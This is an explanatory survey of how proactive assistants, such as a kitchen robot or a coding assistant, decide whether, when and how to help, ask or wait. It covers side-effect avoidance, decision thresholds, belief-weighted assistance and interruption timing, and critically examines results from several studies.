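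Rewarding a robot for keeping tasks possible can give it a reason to interfere with what a person is doing, which researchers call an *interference incentive*. For example, the robot would have a reason to stop the person from taking the last tea bag, so that making tea remains possible. One remedy is to compare the result of the robot's action with what would have happened if it had done nothing, so that it gains nothing by preventing changes that the person makes. The 2020 method avoids the incentive, but it had not yet been extended to unpredictable environments, such as a kitchen with a person in it.

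A designer must also decide whose abilities the robot should preserve. *Be Considerate* (2021) criticises methods that consider only what the system will be able to do later. Such a method could let a tall robot put the mugs on the top shelf because the robot could still make tea, even though a short person couldn't. The paper proposes that a system should consider the wellbeing and agency of others, and lets the designer set how much weight each person or group receives relative to the system's own interests. It also follows an earlier argument that side effects matter only because people dislike them, so the robot has no reason to avoid wiping the counter if everyone is pleased that it did.

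To apply this, the robot needs to know what other people can do and what they care about, so it still has to solve part of the recognition problem. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) listed side effects among several agents as an open question for this reason. It also listed side effects in settings that the system can observe only partly, and a household kitchen has both problems.

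A related approach preserves the person's range of options without using information about which they prefer. It is based on *empowerment*, a measure of how far someone's own choices determine what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. With tea, coffee and soup all available, that is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the robot removes one of them, empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

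The robot makes no guess about the person's goal, so a wrong guess can't mislead it, but it also ignores good evidence about the goal. Removing the tea and removing the soup both reduce the person's options by 0.58 bits, although removing the tea has a derailing risk of 0.72 and removing the soup has a risk of 0.04. People also don't always want more options. Someone who has hidden the biscuits to stop themselves eating them won't want a robot to put them back on the counter.

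Counting options also misses damage to work in progress. If a robot sweeps the screws for a shelf into a tin full of other screws, the person can still build the shelf, so no option has disappeared. The robot would detect the harm only if it counted the time needed to find the screws again. General protection therefore works best as a minimum standard that applies even when the recogniser is confident, with the check against likely plans as an additional step.

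### Working in the same files

A coding assistant can make the same checks. If it renames the developer's new retry function, it changes a name that later edits depend on. If it rewrites a file that the developer has open, it interferes with something the developer is using. If it adds the retries itself, it may duplicate the developer's next step.

Unfinished work is much easier to protect in software than in a kitchen, because files are easy to copy. With a version control system such as Git, the developer and the assistant can each have a separate working copy of the project. The assistant can then edit, test and delete files without changing the developer's copy, and the developer decides when to merge the two sets of changes.

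Working in separate copies only postpones conflicts. If the assistant and the developer change the same lines, the version control system reports a conflict that somebody has to resolve, but it may miss conflicts between changes in different places. For example, if the assistant renames the retry function in its copy while the developer adds a call to the old name in a new file, the merge can succeed and leave a program that doesn't work. The assistant still has to consider what the developer will need next, and someone should run the tests after merging. Separate copies also don't protect anything outside the files, such as a database that both copies use.

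A *lock* reserves a file for one editor at a time. It suits files that are hard to merge, such as images, but it can also disrupt the developer, who has to wait if the assistant locks a file for ten minutes. A lock on one file also does not protect other files that depend on it. As a less restrictive alternative, the assistant can check just before saving whether the file has changed since it last read it. If it has, the assistant reads the file again and reworks its edit.

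When the developer and the assistant have to share one working copy, the assistant will come across changes it didn't make. They may look like mistakes, especially if they are half finished and make a test fail. Some published instructions for coding agents therefore include a rule against reverting such changes unless the user asks. This is a sensible default because it doesn't depend on recognising the developer's plan. The assistant only has to keep track of its own edits and treat everything else as something the developer may still need.

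An instruction is weaker protection than a separate copy because the assistant can misread or fail to follow it, for instance by running a command that resets every file. Any changes the developer hasn't saved in the version history may then be impossible to recover. A designer can reduce this risk by saving a snapshot of the whole project before the assistant starts and by blocking commands that discard changes unless the developer approves them.

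## Deciding whether to help while still unsure

The derailing check estimates how likely an action is to break the person's plan, but some risks are worth taking. A robot that waited for certainty would rarely be useful, because the person would often have done most of the work by then. The robot has to weigh how much its help would save the person against how much trouble a mistake would cause.

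### When help is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that the robot has guessed the goal correctly. Help gains the person B if the guess is right and loses them H if it is wrong. The interruption costs them C either way. On average, helping is worth

pB − (1 − p)H − C.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the robot should help when this is positive, which means when

p > (H + C) / (B + H).

If the interruption costs nothing, the threshold is H / (B + H).

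In the kitchen, the robot estimates a 0.72 probability that the person is making tea. Laying out the tea things would save a tea-maker 4 steps, but someone who wants coffee or soup would need 3 extra steps to put them away. Helping therefore saves steps on average if the probability of tea is above 3/7 = 0.43. At 0.72, the average saving is 0.72 × 4 − 0.28 × 3 = 2.0 steps. If the robot's arrival at the worktop also causes a distraction equivalent to one extra step, the threshold rises to 4/7 = 0.57 and the average saving falls to 1.0 steps.

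Now suppose the worktop is full, and the robot has to move the coffee and soup things to the pantry to make room. A wrong guess then gives the person 20 extra steps. If we ignore the distraction, the threshold rises to 20/24 = 0.83 and helping is worth −2.7, so the robot shouldn't help, even though tea is as likely as before.

Horvitz (1999) worked out this rule for software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. He gave a value to each of the four combinations of whether the system acts and whether the user has the goal. B is the difference that acting makes when the user has the goal, and H is the difference it makes when they don't. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) traces today's proactive agents back to this work. Many of these agents have a separate component that decides whether to speak.

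How sure the system should be before helping depends on the situation. It should be surer when the person is concentrating on another task, because unwanted help then does more harm, and can be less sure when the person is in a hurry and would lose more if it failed to help.

Horvitz's system, LookOut, read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment. Users could set how much they valued each outcome, or set the two thresholds directly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. Horvitz recommended that systems generally do less when they are unsure, but do it correctly.

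### Asking or waiting instead

Suppose the robot can ask, "Are you making tea?" The question sets the person back c steps whatever the answer, but a true answer removes the risk of a mistake, so asking is worth pB − c. With the full worktop and a setback of 1 step, asking is worth 0.72 × 4 − 1 = 1.9, which is better than helping or doing nothing. If the question sets the person back 3 steps, perhaps because they are counting spoonfuls of flour, asking is worth −0.1 and the robot should wait.

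Asking beats waiting when p is above c/B. Helping beats asking when p is above 1 − c/H. With B at 4, the best choice depends on p as follows:

| Harm if wrong | Cost of the question | Wait | Ask | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.67 | Above 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | Below 0.43 | Never | Above 0.43 |
| 20 | 1 | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.95 | Above 0.95 |
| 20 | 3 | Below 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.85 | Above 0.85 |

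The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any number of options. Plotted against p, each option's expected value is a straight line, and the assistant picks the option whose line is highest at the current value of p. The thresholds are the values of p at which the highest line changes. An option whose line is never the highest is never chosen, as happens with asking in the second row.

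An open question, such as "What are you making?", can be worth more than a yes-or-no question. If the robot can save the person 4 steps with any of the three drinks, the open question is worth 4 − 1 = 3 steps, and it is still worth asking even if doing so uses up the equivalent of 3 steps. But the person may need to think more to answer it, and the robot has to understand the reply.

So far, waiting has counted as worth nothing, but Tang and colleagues point out that an assistant that stays silent can still help later. Suppose the person's next action is certain to reveal the drink but leaves only 3 steps to save. Waiting to see whether it is tea is then worth 0.72 × 3, or about 2.2 steps, which is slightly better than asking, and slightly better than laying out the tea things immediately even when a mistake wastes only 3 steps. But if the next action is switching on the kettle, which all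 three drinks need, the robot learns nothing by waiting for it. The robot therefore has to predict both what the person will do next and what it will learn from that.

### Setting the costs

In practice, the hard part is choosing values for the benefits and drawbacks of interrupting. *When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026) surveys research on when always-on assistants should intervene, and organises it around the rule that the expected benefit must outweigh the expected drawbacks. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers modelled these drawbacks rigorously, but their assistants could do little. Since 2024, researchers have had capable assistants but have rediscovered the drawbacks "only in fragments". Some account for false alarms, and others for mental load, breaches of social norms or computing use. An found no work that combined them.

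An also argues that everyday assistance lacks an agreed measure of success. Mobile health researchers can randomly vary whether a phone sends a prompt, then check the effect on an outcome they have already validated, but a kitchen robot has no equivalent outcome to learn from.

Tang and colleagues' survey gives a formula that adds the immediate benefit to any long-term benefit the user endorses, then subtracts the harm from interruptions, questions, mistaken actions and lost privacy. Someone still has to choose a weight for each. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compares assistants without assuming that questions burden everyone equally. It reports how burdensome a question must be for two ways of asking to be equally good. Anyone who finds questions more burdensome than that should prefer the assistant that asks less. With the full worktop, asking about tea gains 2.9 steps before the burden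 of the question is counted, so the robot should ask only if the person considers answering less of a burden than 2.9 steps.

Tang and colleagues argue that an assistant shouldn't weigh a lack of permission against the benefits of acting. If entering a private bedroom carried a penalty of 50 points, a benefit of 51 would justify going in. They therefore remove forbidden actions, along with any action whose probability of severe harm exceeds a fixed limit, before comparing the rest. The assistant also can't infer permission from behaviour. For example, a person who accepted help yesterday hasn't agreed to let the robot into the bedroom today.

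### Committing to one goal or helping with several

Many assistants first decide which goal the person has, often by waiting until one passes a threshold, then help only with that goal. The alternative is to weight the help by belief. For each possible action, the assistant multiplies what the action would save for each goal by the probability of that goal, and adds up the results. Suppose the kettle is empty and a wrong guess costs 3 steps:

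| Robot's action | Tea (0.72) | Coffee (0.24) | Soup (0.04) | Expected steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay out the tea things | 4 | −3 | −3 | 2.0 |
| Lay out the coffee things | −3 | 4 | −3 | −1.3 |
| Fill and boil the kettle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

A robot that had assumed the person was making tea would lay out the tea things, because that helps a tea-maker the most. A robot that acts only when a goal's probability reaches 0.8 would do nothing yet. The belief-weighted robot boils the kettle, and would lay out the tea things instead only if the probability of tea rose above 6/7, or about 0.86.

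*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches with human users. One task was to steer a robot arm towards a bite of food with a joystick. The committing method took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence level it needed to start helping, so it helped for only 31 per cent of the time. The belief-weighted method could turn the fork the right way up and move it towards all the bites before it had identified which one the person wanted. People finished faster with the belief-weighted method, used the joystick less and preferred it. They were also faster with it in an easier grasping task, but had no clear preference there.

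The researchers also had people wrap boxes while a robot stamped other boxes. People spent less time idle and collided with the robot less when it used belief weighting than when it committed to one goal, but the results for total time were mixed. Once the committing robot was sure of the goal, it could plan its movements with a faster method.

Belief weighting doesn't protect the person when the beliefs are wrong. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares it with an assistant that picks a goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and helps with it. When several goals are likely, the belief-weighted assistant acts more decisively. But in the one problem of its kind where the recogniser inferred the wrong goal, the belief-weighted assistant failed, while the one that picked at random sometimes helped.

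### Why guessing can be cheap

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied how much an assistant loses by not knowing the person's goal. In their general model, the person and the assistant take turns. The assistant can see everything except the goal, and it can choose to do nothing. It tries to maximise the person's total reward. They proved that finding the best strategy is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case. Their proof uses an artificial situation in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

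They then simplified the problem. Before each of the person's actions, the assistant prepares for the one it expects. If the preparation suits the person's goal, they use it and gain a bonus of 1. Otherwise, they carry on as they would have done, at no cost. In this version, a greedy assistant that always prepares for the most promising next action does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. The average number of bonuses it misses is at most the *entropy* of the goals, which measures how uncertain the assistant is at the start. For tea, coffee and soup at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is

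−(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 1.49 bits.

The greedy assistant would therefore miss at most about one and a half bonuses per drink, however many steps the drink takes. It makes few mistakes because each mistake is evidence against the goals it had thought most likely.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that unhelpful actions never hurt. With H and C at 0, the threshold is also 0, so the assistant should always try something. The assumption is reasonable for a list of suggested folders that a user can ignore, but not for a robot that moves the coffee to the pantry. The simplified model also assumes that the person is competent and always notices and uses good help, which may not be true of real people.

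Fern and colleagues tested more general versions of the greedy strategy with people in two game-like programs and found that the strategy substantially reduced the work those people had to do. It also compared favourably with a hand-built system for predicting which folder a computer user wanted to open.

### Belief weighting in 500 simulated cases

*Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested helpers that can change a person's surroundings and get in their way. A simulated person, the actor, has to reach a square in one of several rooms. Coloured doors block the rooms, and the matching keys are scattered around. The helper can carry keys and open doors, but it doesn't know which square the actor wants to reach.

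Their method repeats three steps:

1. It estimates which key or door the actor is heading for, from how far the actor's movements depart from the shortest route to each. It then works out how well that key or door fits each goal. Whenever a key or door changes, it starts a new round of recognition with its current beliefs as the priors.
2. For every key or door the helper could deal with, it calculates how many steps this would save the actor under each goal. Picking up a key saves nothing by itself, so the key gets credit for the door it opens.
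3. It weights the savings by belief and chooses the action with the highest total.

In one example, an actor needs 17 steps to fetch a blue key, open the blue door and reach the goal. The helper at first considers two possible goals equally likely, then infers the right one from the actor's first few moves and opens the door. The actor then needs only 11 steps.

Shen and colleagues ran 100 cases for each number of goals from two to six. Without help, the actor needed 40.0 steps on average.

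| Helper | Steps saved | Cases in which it saved any |
|---|---|---|
| Weights help by belief | 13.7 | 65% |
| Commits once a goal passes a threshold | 12.0 | 62% |
| Treats all goals as equally likely | 10.1 | 45% |
| Commits after watching six actions | 9.9 | 58% |
| Takes the nearest key to the nearest door | 4.1 | Not available |

The last helper has no figure because the paper repeats the unaided step counts in that row by mistake.

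The third helper does no recognition, but it saved about three quarters as many steps as the best one, so much of the benefit came from working out which doors are useful for several goals. Recognition made a bigger difference to how often the helper was useful, raising it from 45 to 65 per cent of cases. In the other 35 per cent, the best helper either made no difference or slowed the actor down, and the published rate doesn't separate the two. The savings add up to 34 per cent of all steps, but the average case became only 18.5 per cent shorter, so most of the savings came from long routes.

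Commitment did better than these averages suggest when there were only two goals. It saved 14.5 steps, against 14.4 for belief weighting, and helped in 77 per cent of cases, against 70. With four goals, belief weighting saved 17.0 steps and commitment saved 13.8. An actor heading for a distant goal may pass close to another one, and a helper that has already committed to the nearer goal can't switch.

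However, the committing helper was a weak baseline. It committed as soon as a goal's probability was 0.05 above chance, a threshold of 0.55 with two goals but only 0.22 with six, and it never revised its choice. A helper with a higher threshold, or one that could reconsider, might have narrowed the gap.

The simulation also made helping easier than it would be in a kitchen. The actor always took the best route, noticed every open door and immediately changed its plan to use it. The helper could pass through walls. Neither the helper's effort nor any interruption counted against the helper, so we can't tell from the results whether the steps it saved the actor were worth the disturbance.

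To imitate less orderly people, Shen and colleagues made the actor choose some of its actions at random:

| Random actions | No help | Belief weighting | Threshold commitment | No recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.6 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 44.4 |
| 10% | 63.6 | 47.3 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| 20% | 75.3 | 50.6 | 59.6 | 51.8 |
| 30% | 90.6 | 57.7 | 69.3 | 60.1 |
| 40% | 112.5 | 65.4 | 64.1 | 69.1 |
| 50% | 143.8 | 76.2 | 87.1 | 78.3 |

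The paper claims that belief weighting did best at every level of randomness, but at 40 per cent the threshold method was slightly faster. That result may be a fluke or an error, since the threshold method's actor needed fewer steps at 40 per cent than at 30, despite behaving more randomly. At most levels, commitment did worse than no recognition. Belief weighting beat no recognition at every level, but by at most four steps. If a household's behaviour is hard to predict, a designer may therefore gain more by finding help that suits many goals than by improving the recogniser.

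### Needing help and accepting it

People sometimes accept help that they didn't need. Someone pouring boiling water may say yes when the robot offers to fetch the milk, even though they were about to get it and would rather have finished pouring in peace. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a software assistant that estimates need and acceptance separately. Let n be the probability that the person needs help, and a the probability that they would accept an offer. An unwanted offer costs F, and a missed chance to help costs M. Offering has an expected cost of (1 − a)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of naM, so the assistant should offer when

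a ≥ F / (F + nM).

If the person certainly needs help, this is the same as the H / (B + H) rule, and with F at 3 and M at 4 the threshold is 0.43. The threshold rises to 0.60 if the probability of need is 0.5, and to 0.88 if it is 0.1. Multiplying n by a assumes that need and acceptance are unrelated, although someone who needs help is probably more likely to accept it.

PRISM can also check its estimate of acceptance with a slower round of reasoning before deciding whether to offer help. It does this when the estimate is within 0.1 of the threshold, which happened in about 11 per cent of cases. The check raised the share of wanted offers from 71 to 79 per cent, a larger increase than using the slow reasoning every time.

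Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 recordings of people coding, writing and going about daily life. Three language models voted on whether help was needed and likely to be accepted. In a sample, they agreed with human volunteers 89 per cent of the time. In the main comparison, 77 per cent of PRISM's offers met both conditions, compared with 72 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, the larger model used to train it, and 48 per cent for GPT-4o. Human experts put PRISM's figure at 74 per cent. The figure fell to 70 per cent when PRISM considered only need, and to 46 per cent when it considered only acceptance.

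These results show that PRISM makes better offers, but not that it is better at judging when to stay silent. Its percentages imply 231 offers in 233 recordings, 178 wanted and 53 unwanted. In the other two recordings it missed a chance to help, so it never correctly stayed silent. DeepSeek-R1 made 217 offers and correctly stayed silent 13 times. The paper's false-alarm rate of 23 per cent is the share of PRISM's offers that were unwanted. Measured as a share of the occasions when silence was right, the rate is 100 per cent.

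A threshold that varies with need also requires accurate probabilities. When Fu and colleagues applied it to a model they hadn't yet trained for the task, the F₁ score was 0.70, compared with 0.81 for a fixed threshold of 0.5. Errors in the probabilities matter most when a wrong guess does a lot of harm. For example, a robot might estimate the probability of tea at 0.9 when it is really 0.75. If laying out the tea things saves 4 steps when the guess is right and wastes 3 when it is wrong, the robot should still do it. If a wrong guess wastes 20 steps, the robot's estimate implies an average gain of 1.6 steps, but the actual result is an average loss of 2.

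An assistant can't easily correct these estimates from experience. As Tang and colleagues note, it sees whether people accept its offers, but when it stays silent it doesn't find out whether they wanted help. If the robot never offers help while someone is pouring, it won't learn whether this person would welcome it. PRISM's training partly compensates by giving more weight to responses from situations where offers were rare, but this can't work where the assistant made no offers.

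### Moving to see better

An assistant can also reduce its uncertainty by moving. If the person's back hides the cupboard, the robot could step to one side to see what they take out. Suppose this distracts the person enough to set them back half a step, but always reveals the drink in time. With the full worktop, moving is worth 0.72 × 4 − 0.5 = 2.4 steps, more than the 1.9 for asking.

This is *active goal recognition*. Zhang and colleagues, whose example was placing a single motion sensor, also tested an observer that moves around a grid and can see only the area in front of it. They measured its certainty by summing the squared probabilities of the goals. Three equally likely goals score 0.33, the robot's beliefs about tea, coffee and soup score 0.72² + 0.24² + 0.04² = 0.58, and complete certainty scores 1. One version simulates possible moves and chooses those that should raise this score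 most over the coming steps. A simpler version heads for the person's most likely position.

Each case had three possible goals. The simpler version identified the right one in 60 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the grid and how far away the person started. An observer that searched for the person and followed them, but learned nothing from failing to see them, managed 16 to 66 per cent. The version that planned ahead did best on the large grid when it started near the person, at 86 per cent, but managed only 30 per cent when it started far away. It could simulate only about four steps ahead there, often too few to reach a point where it would see anything.

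The observer could cross obstacles, had no other work to do and never affected the person. But a kitchen robot has to treat its own movements as possible interruptions, and the best place to watch from may not be the best place to help. Shen and colleagues note that staying close to someone may improve the robot's predictions when the most useful job is in another room. Neither their helper nor the belief-weighted method that Javdani and colleagues tested plans its moves to gain information.

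Using the certainty score also means treating every difference between goals as worth knowing. A robot that is going to boil the kettle next doesn't yet need to know whether the person wants tea or coffee. It should move for a better view, or ask, only when what it learns could change what it does.

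## Choosing the moment to interrupt or ask

A question worth asking can still come at a bad moment. The calculation that compares acting, asking and waiting needs estimates of how much a question would disrupt the person and how useful the answer would be. Both estimates change as the task goes on.

### Losing one's place

*Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* explains that an interrupted person has to deal with the interruption, form an intention to return to the first task, and remember how far they had got. Someone who is only distracted, for example by a loud conversation nearby, just has to ignore the distraction. Psychologists often measure the after-effects of an interruption by the *resumption lag*, the time between finishing with the interruption and taking the next step of the original task. Many experiments, including work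 by Altmann and colleagues, have found that interrupted people take longer and make more errors. People also often forget to return to the original task.

A common explanation is the *memory for goals* model, in which the most active goal determines what a person does, and a goal fades while the person attends to something else. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* describes an extension of the model that covers losing one's place in a sequence. People store the order of the steps as general knowledge, but they remember each completed step as a separate event, and the latest event is normally the strongest memory. If that memory fades during an interruption, they may repeat or skip a step.

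On this account, an interruption should do the most harm during steps that leave no visible trace. A cook who stops to answer a robot can see afterwards that the kettle is full, but can't see whether the soup already has salt in it. The open salt packet on the worktop might remind them, so the robot makes the problem worse if it tidies the packet away while the cook is answering.

Longer interruptions cause more errors. *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning* reports an experiment in which 65 people learned a procedure with a fixed order of steps. They made sequence errors 6.8 per cent of the time after short interruptions and 22.3 per cent after long ones. With the other factors set aside, the length of the interruption accounted for 64 per cent of the remaining variation in errors. It made no difference whether people had an acronym to help them remember the steps. A robot should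 therefore prefer a question that the person can answer with one word, unless a longer answer would be much more useful.

People may partly adapt to frequent interruptions. *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* compared groups who experienced between 24 and 214 interruptions. All the groups made more sequence errors in interrupted tasks than in uninterrupted ones, but the error rate in interrupted tasks fell as interruptions became more frequent. This is a weak argument for interrupting more often, because the most interrupted group had about nine times as many interruptions as the least interrupted, and could have made more errors in total even at a lower rate.

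### Interrupting between units of work

A *breakpoint* is a moment between two units of work, when the person has less to keep in mind. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 study by Iqbal, Adamczyk, Bailey and a colleague, which showed that mental workload falls at the boundaries between parts of a task.

A robot that recognises plans can predict some of these boundaries. If its plan library divides "make tea" into heating water, preparing the mug and pouring, then switching on the kettle completes the first part. The person may also have to wait for the water.

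Kuo and colleagues looked for good moments to interrupt programmers. They added an assistant to JetBrains' code editor, Fleet, and 15 professional developers used it for five days on their own work. The assistant offered to improve the code when a developer gave the editor's AI an unclear instruction, declined an edit the AI had made, or *committed* their changes (saved them to the project's history).

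Developers opened 52 per cent of the 155 offers that followed a commit and 46 per cent of the 35 that followed an unclear instruction. They opened only 31 per cent of the 39 that followed a declined edit, and actively dismissed 62 per cent of them. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

The results fit the idea of breakpoints, but the type of help changed along with the moment. After a commit, the developer got a review of work they had just finished. After declining an edit, they got more help from an AI whose work they had just rejected, which might be unwelcome at any time. The offer after a commit also appeared in a corner of the screen, while the other offers appeared near the cursor.

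The sample was small and self-selected. The developers came from JetBrains's own research panel and already used AI tools at least once a week. Of the 29 who qualified, only 15 took an active part, and the number of machines in use fell from 18 to 8 by the fifth day. The 21-point difference between commits and declined edits could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 38 points if every offer were independent. Offers to the same developer aren't, so the true uncertainty is greater.

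Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to interpret unprompted suggestions, compared with 101.4 seconds for ones they had requested. They take this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. But they measured the time until the developer accepted or copied the code, so the averages leave out rejected suggestions. The unprompted suggestions were also mostly patches that the developer could apply directly. Only 15 per cent were examples to adapt, compared with 42 per cent of the requested ones. A patch probably takes less time to deal with than an example, whenever it arrives.

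### Frequency, visibility and control

Help can be disruptive for reasons other than timing. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), 18 people programmed with three versions of an assistant. The first responded only to requests. The second also offered help unprompted, following rules meant to time its offers to task boundaries. The third, called Codellaborator, added a cursor showing where the assistant was working and let people discuss particular lines of code beside those lines.

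People understood the second version's responses faster than the first's, but it disrupted their work and left them less aware of what the assistant was doing. Codellaborator disrupted them significantly less, even though it also started conversations without being asked. Codellaborator had two extra features, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. A household robot could apply the same idea by moving slowly into the cook's view before asking a question.

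How often an assistant makes suggestions also matters. In Chen, Zhu and colleagues' randomised study *Need Help?* (2025), 65 students spent 20 minutes programming with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. Two versions waited until the student had been idle for five seconds, and left at least 20 seconds between rounds of suggestions. The third left only five seconds between rounds.

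All three versions helped students pass more of the tests for their code, with average gains of 12 to 18 per cent. But while 90 per cent of students preferred the basic 20-second version to ordinary chat, only 47 per cent preferred the five-second one, which some called distracting or annoying. An assistant can therefore improve people's work even if they would rather not use it.

The faster version also showed five suggestions at a time instead of three and had less guidance in its prompt, so frequency may not explain the whole drop in preference. The proactive assistants had access to the students' code and the ordinary chat assistant didn't, so some of the improvement in test results may have come from that access rather than from offering suggestions unprompted.

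*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) separated the timing of help from its content more cleanly. The study gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles and a program that could make the next few moves of the shortest solution. The program helped either when the person pressed a button or after they had been idle for a period they had chosen before starting. Both time and help cost money from a small budget. People did about equally well in both conditions, but those using the idle timer had a more positive view of the AI. People might also want to choose how long a household robot waits before it offers help.

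### What a pause means

An idle timer can't distinguish someone who is stuck from someone who is thinking. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, a study by Google DeepMind and Cornell University. For a week, 16 employees of a large software company wrote their own texts in an editor with AI "partners" that they had designed themselves. One might look for claims that lacked evidence, and another might suggest what a character could be thinking.

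When the writer paused for five seconds, finished a sentence or selected text, a language model checked whether any partner suited the situation, according to conditions the writer had set. If one did, one or two small tags appeared beside the text. The writer could click a tag to read the suggestion, then ask the partner to write or revise the passage. Tags that the writer didn't click faded after 15 seconds.

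| What the writer had just done | Offers | Ignored | Opened only | Opened and asked the AI to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| Finished a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

Writers ignored more than half of the offers that came at the end of a sentence. The end of a sentence looks like a breakpoint, but the writer may still be in the middle of a thought. Writers responded best to offers that came when they selected text, although selecting text is already close to asking for help. In interviews, they judged the timing more by whether an offer matched what they were trying to do than by which event had triggered it.

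Writers ignored 58 per cent of the offers overall, yet gave the offers' timing an average score of 7.9 out of 10. They said the tags were easy to ignore, so a low response rate doesn't necessarily mean an assistant is disruptive. A robot could similarly show "Tea?" on a small screen instead of saying it aloud. Better inference alone doesn't solve the timing problem. The assistant in *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) tried to infer what kind of thinking a writer was doing, but people still reported problems with its timing and with their sense of control.

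### When an answer is worth most

An assistant that waits for a breakpoint may get its answer too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer depends on when it arrives. They gave AI agents 84 tasks, each missing a piece of information, and supplied that information partway through. They set each delay as a percentage of the number of actions the agent needed with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so their skill at asking didn't affect the results.

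The clearest results came from tasks that involved using software tools. The table gives the average chance that an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts:

| Missing information | Told at the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Which data to use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

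Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10 per cent of the run, but their figures show a slightly less abrupt fall. An answer at 10 per cent raised the success rate by 0.38 compared with never getting one, and an answer at 30 per cent still raised it by 0.10, about a quarter as much. The tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, which put the 10 per cent point at the first or second action, so the agents needed to know the goal almost from the start.

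Other answers can still help late in a task. In a separate set of code-repair tasks, agents that learned a missing rule 90 per cent of the way through succeeded 68 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for those that never learned it. This contradicts the broader claim in the paper's summary that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none. Some task groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

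To explain the pattern, Gulati and colleagues use the idea of *commitment*. If C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information, then

value of the answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − C).

Suppose a robot doesn't know which drink the person wants. If it has only filled and boiled the kettle, C is 0, because all three drinks need hot water. If it then takes two more actions to lay out the tea things, C rises to ½, and the person's answer can be worth at most half as much as at the start.

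When the agents decided for themselves when to ask, they asked too late or not at all. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent. Their first questions came on average 43 and 50 per cent of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Early questions and later breakpoints

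The experiment counted only the harm to the agents' own work, and nobody had to stop what they were doing to answer. When a person is busy with a task, an answer may be most useful early, well before the next breakpoint.

Both considerations favour asking at the very start. Someone who has just walked into the kitchen isn't yet partway through a task, and the robot hasn't committed to anything. But the robot may also have no sign that the person wants a drink, and the person's next action might make the question unnecessary.

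Once the person is busy, the robot should wait to ask if waiting will reduce the disruption by more than it reduces the value of the answer. Suppose the person is counting spoonfuls of flour. Asking now would save them 4 steps but set them back 3, for a net gain of 1 step. In a minute they will finish counting, and the question will set them back only 1 step. If the answer will still save 3 steps, asking then will give a net gain of 2. But if the robot spends that minute laying out the wrong things, the answer might save only 1 step, leaving no net gain.

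The robot can therefore lose less time while it waits by starting with work that suits every likely goal, such as boiling the kettle. A coding assistant can try one interpretation in a separate copy of the project. Questions about details, such as which mug to use, can usually wait for a breakpoint, because less of the work depends on the answer.

### A budget for questions

An assistant that chooses its moments well can still ask too often. *Ask Less, Ask Better* tested an *interruption budget*, a limit on how many optional questions an agent may ask during a task. Eight language models handled customer-service and shopping requests from simulated users, who revealed some of their preferences only when asked.

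The researchers gave each question a cost of between 1 and 3 units of attention. Every question cost 1 unit, with up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if it was avoidable, for instance because the user had already answered it. They compared each budget with unlimited questions:

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
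|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column makes small budgets look better than they are, because an agent that asked nothing would already have earned about 72 per cent of the total reward. The last column is a better measure of the reward lost by keeping to the budget. Even so, questions beyond the third earned only about half as much reward per unit of attention as questions did on average.

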